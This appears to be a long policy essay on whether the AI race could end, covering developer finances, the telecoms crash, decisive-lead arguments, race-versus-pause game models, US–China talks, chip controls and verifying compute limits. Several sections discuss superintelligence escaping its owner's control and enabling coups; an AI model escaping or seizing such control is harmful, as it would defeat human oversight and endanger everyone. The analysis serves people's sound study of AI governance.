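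AI spending could last at least as long as Apollo's even if it takes a bigger share of output, because a data centre can earn back its cost. Investors will keep paying for new ones as long as they expect to get their money back. NASA had almost nothing to sell, so taxpayers had to pay for every rocket. Apollo also became cheaper once engineers had developed the rockets, whereas AI companies have no agreed end point and usually follow each model with a more expensive one.

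### How companies run out of money

Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner by votes on known dates, but nobody will vote on AI spending as a whole. If private money ran out, lenders would first ask for higher interest or refuse to renew loans. Companies would then cancel data centres they had not started. Weaker companies would sell themselves to stronger ones or go bankrupt, so one rival could fail while the others grew.

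OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with very different finances. The operating losses in the table come from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's revenue and commitments come from *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026), and OpenAI's computing plan comes from *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

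| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest revenue | About $50 billion a year, at November's rate | $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year |
| Operating loss in the latest quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Future spending | $856 billion planned for computing | $895 billion in commitments |
| Latest fundraising | Seeking $20 billion | $81 billion from its sale of shares in November |

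Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI's revenue at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below the company's target. Its operating loss was larger than its revenue. Anthropic lost about three cents for every dollar it took in. It also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, explains that most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

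OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is all cash, it would last about three years at this rate. The $20 billion that OpenAI is struggling to raise would cover only six more months, so failing to raise it would be embarrassing but would not put the company out of business.

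The longer term is harder. In July OpenAI told investors that it would burn $278 billion by 2030, even with revenue growing tenfold (Shilov, 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*). It would therefore need to raise over $100 billion more. Its burn for 2026 is already about 80 per cent above forecast.

Investors have so far been choosing between rivals more than abandoning AI. OpenAI originally wanted to raise $30 billion but lowered its target when demand was weak. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic as saying, "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI." If OpenAI has to slow down because its backers prefer Anthropic, its exhaustion would not de-escalate the race.

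### The telecoms crash

In the telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002, lenders turned against a whole industry. Companies had borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay optical fibre, each hurrying because the others were building. Many believed a claim from WorldCom, a large American carrier, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic grows almost 2,000-fold at WorldCom's rate and eightfold at Odlyzko's.

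Technology shares began to fall in March 2000, and the carriers found it increasingly hard to borrow while most of their fibre lay idle. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 owing about $12 billion. WorldCom followed that July after admitting to accounting fraud. Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate that month that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion in market value. Capital spending by American carriers roughly halved between 2000 and 2003.

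Meanwhile the internet kept growing. The number of high-speed lines in the United States rose from about 7 million at the end of 2000 to about 20 million two years later. Engineers had learned to send many colours of light through one fibre, so existing cables could carry the extra traffic. A company owned by the Singaporean state bought most of Global Crossing for $250 million. The new owner could charge low prices and still make money because it had not paid for the original construction.

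So the race to lay fibre ended, but the technology kept advancing. Exhaustion was one cause. The glut of fibre also drove down the price of carrying data, which made a new cable less worth having even for a company that could afford one.

An AI crash would probably do more damage to the technology. Fibre lasts for decades, so internet users could manage for years with what was already laid. An AI chip loses much of its value within a few years, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. The buildings and power connections would last, but companies usually train each new generation of frontier models on more computing power than the one before. Researchers would still find better methods, but without new chips AI developers would have to rely on those alone.

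### The case that the funding will stop

The companies need a great deal of new revenue to justify what they are building. To recover the $740 billion cost of what they build in 2026 over six years and earn 8 per cent a year on it, they would need about $160 billion a year after paying for electricity and staff. If the assets last twelve years on average, the companies would need about $98 billion a year. Another year of building at the same rate would add as much again.

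OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading sellers of frontier AI, together have revenue of about $118 billion a year, though the new data centres have other customers too. Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of its current revenue, and EconoTimes reports that this total excludes another $150–175 billion in expected computing payments.

These companies also depend on each other. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from larger companies, which borrow or spend their savings to build it, so the $3 trillion and Anthropic's $895 billion include some of the same computers. If a large customer could not pay, its supplier would lose the rent but still owe its debt, and lenders would then examine every other supplier more closely. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell 12 per cent in a day in early December after news of OpenAI's stalled revenue.

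The older businesses that pay for much of the construction are growing more slowly. Google's search revenue rose 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, 17 per cent in the second and 12 per cent in the third. Alphabet's shares then fell almost 13 per cent in their worst trading day ever, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Fast growth in AI is evidently no longer enough to reassure investors about cash.

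Long contracts make a sudden stop more likely, even though they sustain spending at first. A company that has signed a 30-year lease cannot easily build a little less next year. It may have to keep paying until it runs short of money, then cut everything it can still cancel.

### The case that it will not

Customers do want what the data centres provide. Microsoft's cloud business grew 48 per cent in the third quarter, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Much of the AI industry has been struggling to keep up with demand, whereas the fibre companies had mostly built ahead of it. Some of this demand comes from AI companies spending investors' money, so it could shrink quickly if those investors left.

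The largest companies can also afford a long period of poor returns. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Microsoft generated almost $183 billion in cash from its operations in its latest financial year. That is more than it plans to invest in 2026. Alphabet and Meta could return to positive cash flow by building less, and they would still have their advertising businesses, whereas Global Crossing had no such business to fall back on.

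AI is also getting cheaper to run. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens, or pieces of words, between November 2022 and October 2024. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore achieve more each year. But as prices fall, a seller needs many more customers, or much harder tasks, to earn the same revenue, so cheaper AI helps the technology survive more than it helps companies repay the money they borrowed to build it.

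Governments might step in if investors left. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence. Replacing the four companies' capital spending would take about three-quarters of that, which Congress would be very unlikely to approve. Covering OpenAI's cash burn would take less than 5 per cent of the defence budget, so the government could afford to keep one or two frontier developers going through a crash. It has already bought into the industry, taking a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

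A sharp fall in spending is quite plausible, especially if revenue stays flat at more than one developer. A complete halt to frontier work is much less likely, because the richest companies would have to stop paying for AI and governments would have to let them, even though either could fund a smaller effort.

### Limits that money cannot quickly remove

A company may also slow down because it cannot get electricity or chips. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Microsoft was still willing and able to pay, although the total alone would have looked like a small fall in effort.

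*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost and power needs of the leading AI supercomputers had both doubled every year since 2019. The largest in March 2025 had hardware worth $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. If the trend continued, the largest in 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. The International Energy Agency warned in *Energy and AI* (2025) that strained electricity grids could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. Chips are another constraint, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones and needs years to build a factory.

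Such shortages can postpone exhaustion by preventing companies from building more than they can sell. They can also hasten it, because a company that has bought chips but has no power to run them pays interest on equipment that earns nothing while it goes out of date.

### Signs that exhaustion has begun

Trouble should show up first when companies try to raise money. Investors would turn down new shares, lenders would demand higher interest on data-centre debt, and suppliers would have to lend customers the money to buy their products. Some of this is already happening. OpenAI has struggled to complete its fundraising, and Oracle plans to rely partly on financing from suppliers and advance payments from customers.

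Falling rents for AI chips would be another early sign, since they would reduce what data centres earn. The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates around the start of December. The report is hard to reconcile with Hood's remark about demand five weeks earlier, unless the surplus is mainly in older chips or at smaller firms.

Revenue is useful evidence only if companies measure it consistently. OpenAI prefers an annualised figure, which projects recent sales over a full year. In September it told investors that this figure was $50 billion, almost $20 billion less than it had said a month earlier. Audited quarterly results would be much better evidence, and OpenAI will have to publish them if it goes public in 2027 as planned.

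Stronger evidence that money was running out would come later, when companies cancelled leases or cut their spending plans and gave lack of money as the reason. None of the four largest had done so by the end of October. A company's use of its remaining cash would help distinguish exhaustion from lost interest. If it stopped buying back shares and sold other businesses to keep building, it would still want to compete but be running out of ways to pay. If it cut AI spending and returned the savings to shareholders, it would more likely have decided that competing was not worth the money.

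### Whether a bust would cross the Pacific

China's effort is smaller and depends less on American investors. The e-commerce company Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, and later said it would spend more. Amazon plans to invest four times Alibaba's original pledge in 2026 alone. The Chinese state set up a fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024 to support chipmaking. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify in March 2025, and China 15 per cent. They estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain.

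An American crash would therefore not cut off most of China's money, and officials in Beijing might see a chance to catch up. But Chinese developers would feel less pressure to hurry and have fewer American advances to learn from. Some might also find it harder to persuade investors that AI would be profitable. Bankrupt American companies would have chips to sell cheaply, though export controls could keep the best of them out of China. China would most likely slow down somewhat, but much less than the United States.

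A Chinese crash would probably have even less effect on American companies, which are mostly racing each other. Google would still have to worry about OpenAI and Anthropic if every Chinese developer stopped. Britain likewise kept building battleships after Germany cut back.

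## Whether the AI prize could lose its value

A company or government that can still afford frontier AI may decide that leading is not worth the money. The decision depends on what it hopes to win. The AI race offers at least four prizes: prestige, revenue, military advantage and the hope of a decisive lead. Coming second matters far more for some of these than for others.

Prestige goes mostly to whoever is first, but no AI developer stays first for long. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. On 17 November Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it. A developer that loses the lead can regain it within months, so a single victory is unlikely to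 end the contest for prestige the way Apollo 11 did in the space race.

Second place is worth a lot when the prize is revenue. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* asks who "won" the electricity race. Thomas Edison got rich, but every developed country has electricity today. Likewise, OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The bigger threat to this prize is that AI may become too cheap to earn anyone much money. Hindustan Times' *Today’s AI infrastructure could be toast tomorrow* (2026) argues that customers will have less reason to keep renting AI once they can afford to own and run it. Many Chinese developers already give their models away, and Asia Times reports that Chinese models lead in downloads on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

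A military lead is worth more the longer it lasts. A Lawfare article predicts that AI weapons will spread even faster than earlier ones, because digital technology is fairly easy to copy, and that a temporary lead will bring only minimal rewards. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that AI will follow the pattern of nuclear weapons, think rival states can match the most advanced AI abilities within months. But a few months could matter a great deal in a war, and a government that fears an attack cannot count on catching up in time.

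Second place is nearly worthless only if the winner can hope for a decisive lead, meaning one large enough to dominate every other country. In *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. According to the paper, the case for racing assumes that someone can build AGI soon, that controlling it first would bring a decisive lead, that a country's security depends on who gets that lead, and that others are racing too or soon will. If AGI would not bring a decisive lead, losing is much less frightening, because the winner could not dominate the losers and they might catch up.

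### A race without a finish line

Many critics of the race doubt that anyone can win a decisive lead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to change the world profoundly but slowly.

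A new ability has to become a useful product before it can affect anyone. People then have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt. A better model does little to speed up those later steps. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are now obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release, until OpenAI made the switch to them automatic.

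If they are right, a country gains more from using AI widely than from having the best model for a few months. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument from three industrial revolutions. As UBS summarises his view, a country's power depends less on inventing a technology first than on spreading it through the economy. Britain, for example, led early in steam power but later lost its dominance to the United States and Germany.

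Governments that accepted this would lose interest in being first to AGI, but they might not spend less on AI. Some American officials have already moved in this direction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, who led the Trump administration's AI policy, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Supplying the world with AI would also take many chips and data centres, so governments would still compete, but over exports instead of research.

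### Whether China wants the same prize

China's published plans fit the view that spreading AI matters most. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of its national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative's aims are to use AI across industries, boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". It also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state-led attempt at AGI would require.

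Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, goes further. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He worked on the research behind the *Transformer* article, so his conclusion and the article's are not independent.

American companies have used the story to oppose safety rules, win military contracts and ask for looser copyright law. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later decided that the claim was a sales pitch.

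People with something to sell can still be right, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Their spending is hard to interpret. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. That sounds as if they lack the means more than the interest. If they could buy all the chips they wanted and still did not pursue AGI, we could be more confident that they did not value it.

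China could also join an AI race late, as the Soviet Union did in the Moon race. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race may push China into one.

### How a lead could compound

People who think a decisive lead is possible expect AI to take over the work of improving AI. Each improvement would then speed up the next, so a small lead could grow into an enormous one.

If AI's abilities double every year, a leader that is six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. But suppose any developer whose AI reaches a certain level can then double its abilities every month. By the time the follower reaches that level, the leader has doubled six times, so the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable.

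Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, partly so that it would have room to slow down later and make the technology safe. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies.

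Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI cannot redesign itself around obstacles outside it, such as slow-moving organisations. The follower might also steal the leader's work, as Soviet spies stole from the Manhattan Project. And a follower with nuclear weapons might remain safe. Rendall and colleagues cite the arms-race theorist James Fearon as arguing that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces.

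The two camps are closer than they first appear, because much of their dispute is about how likely a sudden break is. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the idea of normal technology "unless and until" such a break occurs, for example because AI starts improving itself.

### What the results of 2026 suggest

Japan's Fifth Generation project and its rivals faded because their machines fell short of their backers' promises. Frontier AI did not disappoint in that way in 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*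 (2026).

Test scores also rose quickly. The best score on Epoch's index had been climbing by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning puzzles that people can solve, the best models scored below 1 per cent in March. By November Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

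The economic results were weaker. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn even though its newest model was roughly level with the best. Anthropic's revenue was still growing, so some customers may simply have switched suppliers. Output per hour across the American economy was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

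Narayanan and Kapoor predict rapid technical progress with modest economic effects. On 10 November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) repeated that human and organisational change would limit the pace more than AI's abilities would. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about their theory, which makes it hard to test in the short run.

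The evidence on whether AI can do AI research, which bears more directly on a decisive lead, is mixed. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that AI agents reduced ten measurable faults in small models, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Judging which research is worth doing seems harder for AI. Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that new models did no better than guessing when picking the stronger of two research proposals.

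A disappointment like the Fifth Generation therefore looks unlikely in the near future. Investors could still decide that the revenue is too small, but that would matter much less to a government seeking a decisive lead, because it would not need the technology to make a profit.

### When winning looks dangerous

A prize can also lose its value when winning it comes to look dangerous. Gorbachev's advisers came close to this view when they argued that military superiority no longer brought security. The argument is stronger for superintelligence, because the winner might not be able to control what it had built.

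*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts the main assumption behind the race, that superintelligence would let its owner overwhelm any other country, and argues that this assumption makes racing self-defeating. One reason is that rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. Rivals might not attack if they did not understand what was at stake, but then the leader would have no reason to race them. The leader could try to hide the project, but one that large would be very hard to keep secret. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

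A country that avoided war would still have to keep control of its AI, because a system that could defeat any army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman also think a decisive lead requires AI to improve very suddenly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Even an obedient superintelligence could ruin the country that built it. The company, project leader or security officials in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and could stage a coup. The United States might therefore lose its democracy as a result of a race meant to protect democracy from China.

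Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that joins the race may be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to bomb the data centres of a country with nuclear weapons. War would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, or if the race worsened a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories. Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use it to work on safety, partly because the winning government might not want to slow down.

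A country may keep pursuing a technology it considers dangerous if it thinks stopping is riskier. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it chooses to build.

They nevertheless think both countries would stop if each trusted the other to do so. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each therefore prefers to hold back if the other does, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will is greater than one in nine. But this result depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 12 instead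 of 2, the countries would face a prisoner's dilemma.

### How much danger would be enough

The value of racing alone depends on how dangerous racing is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this link. In a simplified version, two equal rivals each choose to race or to pause. A side that pauses takes time to make its AI safe but may still win. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 0, and a loss of control is worth −2 to both sides, whoever causes it. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 80 per cent of the time.

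The danger in the table is the chance that a side that wins by racing loses control. If the danger is 20 per cent, for example, winning by racing is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A side that races alone wins 80 per cent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

| Danger | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
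| 20 per cent | 0.50 | 0.32 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| 40 per cent | 0.50 | −0.16 | −0.44 | −0.50 |

At 5 per cent, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Above 12.5 per cent, each prefers to pause if the other pauses, but still races if the other races. Above about 17 per cent, pausing together is better than racing even for a side certain to win. Above 33 per cent, each side should pause even if the other races.

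A smaller prize lowers the level of danger above which pausing together is the better choice. If the loser of a safe race keeps half the value of winning, because the lead is not decisive, that level falls from 12.5 per cent to about 6 per cent. So governments would need less fear to stop if they came to doubt that the lead would be decisive.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) concludes, by contrast, that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not slow the race. In Tan's model, a catastrophe hits both sides equally whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when each side decides whether to wait.

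We can reproduce the effect in the example by assuming that a side that pauses alone always loses. Pausing then no longer makes a disaster less likely, while racing offers a chance of winning safely, so a side should race unless disaster is certain. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether one side can make the world safer by holding back. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will keep racing regardless, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model a careful developer can still win.

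### Rivals who disagree about the danger

Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as known and leave differing beliefs about it for future work. A pause is much harder to achieve when the two sides disagree about how likely a disaster is. Suppose one side puts the danger at 20 per cent and the other at 5. The confident side races whatever the other does. The worried side would gladly pause if the other did, but it estimates that pausing alone is worth −0.12 and racing is worth 0, so it races too.

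If the worried side raised its estimate of the danger to 40 per cent, it would pause, but the confident side would carry on. Even if both sides put the danger at 20 per cent, each would pause only if it thought the other was at least 40 per cent likely to do so.

Experts do disagree by about this much. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

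Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about AI, citing President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries founded. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also kept racing, though all three signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Each may have thought the risk was worth taking, or that stopping alone would not reduce it.

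## Whether the AI rivals could agree to slow down and check on each other

AI company leaders who believe stopping alone would achieve nothing might still stop if their rivals did. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks about AI, but they have not agreed to limit anything either country builds.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Chinese and US officials discussed AI at trade consultations just before President Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes two arrangements that the visit produced. One is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet again by November. The other is a channel for the two governments to contact each other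 about serious AI incidents, though they did not say what would count as an incident.

The two governments do not even use the same name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses only the term "artificial intelligence".

Xi said at the summit that countries should keep AI "always under human control". But he and Trump both rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down (Al Jazeera, *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

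On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list those topics. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what either side should do after an alert.

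Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would be very hard to check, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds would still count as involved.

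Neither government appears to have reported a separate November session of the dialogue, though they may count the Shenzhen meeting as one. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The unfinished business for that meeting is mostly about tariffs, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

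A channel for reporting incidents could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, a quick explanation might stop China from treating the break-in as an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, though both kept building missiles.

### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new limits also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the best chip China could buy with a licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese firms had ordered few of them because China was trying to make its own.

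These controls slow one rival without its consent, so they are part of the race and not an agreement to end it. The United States could later offer to relax them in return for limits on Chinese training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) wants Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping the controls. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would benefit commercially if Chinese competitors stayed short of chips, but he has also asked for rules that would slow his own company.

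The opposing view is that the controls only delay China. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, accept that the controls have slowed China's progress but expect it to build very powerful AI anyway, partly because scarcity has taught its researchers to use chips efficiently. The controls may also make a future limit harder to check, because American officials know much less about chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers than about chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes.

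### What a limit would have to count

Nuclear inspectors could usually measure something physical. Under the INF Treaty, they measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI has no comparable test. Nobody can yet examine a model and prove to every expert's satisfaction that it will not do something dangerous.

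An agreement could instead limit the amount of computing used in a training run, which developers measure by the total number of arithmetic operations. That total depends on how many chips they use, how fast the chips are and how long they run. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training and needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The table shows how long different numbers of these chips would take to reach a low limit of 10²⁴ operations and a high limit of 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

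| H100 chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city. Its buildings and cooling equipment are visible to satellites, and a foreign government could probably find it without help. Only sites of about this size could break a high limit quickly, so that limit would be fairly easy to monitor. A low limit would be much harder to monitor, because a thousand chips could break it in a month, and they would fit in an ordinary office building and cost perhaps $30 million.

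Algorithms and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder still to monitor. An employee could carry the weights of a large model out of a building on a few portable drives, and a better algorithm may be a few pages of text. Private companies also do most AI development, and they improve their models within months, while negotiators needed nine years to produce START.

### The draft treaty of 2025

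The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that any other country could join.

The members would first find and register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a site that inspectors could monitor. Inspectors would also watch chip factories, so that new chips went straight into the register.

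The members would then limit what people did with the chips. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance and let inspectors monitor them, but could carry out smaller ones freely. People could keep using existing models that the members considered safe.

Finally, the members would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier. They would enforce this ban with interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. Against a country that broke the rules or refused to join, they could use measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

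The registered chips would be the easiest part to check. Suppose a government had tens of thousands of them and secretly used 1 per cent for a banned run. If inspectors examined 300 registered chips at random and could tell what each had been used for, they would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one chip from the banned run.

This does nothing about chips missing from the register. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Gathered in one place, 140,000 chips as fast as H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in five hours. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, but a government that wanted to cheat would need only a small fraction of them.

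The ban on research looks even weaker, because inspectors would have to detect people thinking and sharing notes. MIRI included the ban because better methods would undermine a fixed limit on computing power. In the decade before the draft, they roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every eight months. If that continued in secret, after 32 months a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had previously needed 1.6 × 10²⁵, not much less than was used to train GPT-4. The limit would have to keep falling, and each cut would bring smaller clusters within its scope.

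AI has made this problem worse since MIRI published the draft. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its software, according to Quartz (2026). A country could therefore stop training new models and still use its existing ones to look for better algorithms. To detect this, inspectors would have to know what people were asking the models to do.

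MIRI's own researchers thought that the treaty would have been enough if governments had adopted it at once, but that new methods could undermine it. They also acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### Inspectors and secrets

An inspector who can tell what a chip is doing may also learn things the host wants to hide, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. A data centre can contain model weights worth billions of dollars, private messages from millions of customers and work for the armed forces. An inspector could also note where the power and cooling systems are vulnerable, which would help anyone planning to sabotage the site.

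Their condition for a deal also shows how much detection a deal on AI would require. In the table, the first column is the chance that a cheater would finish a decisive system before anyone could respond. The gain is how much better off the cheater would be if it succeeded than if it were caught, and the reward is what both sides save by not racing. The figures are invented. The weight on the next period is 0.8 and cheating costs 1.

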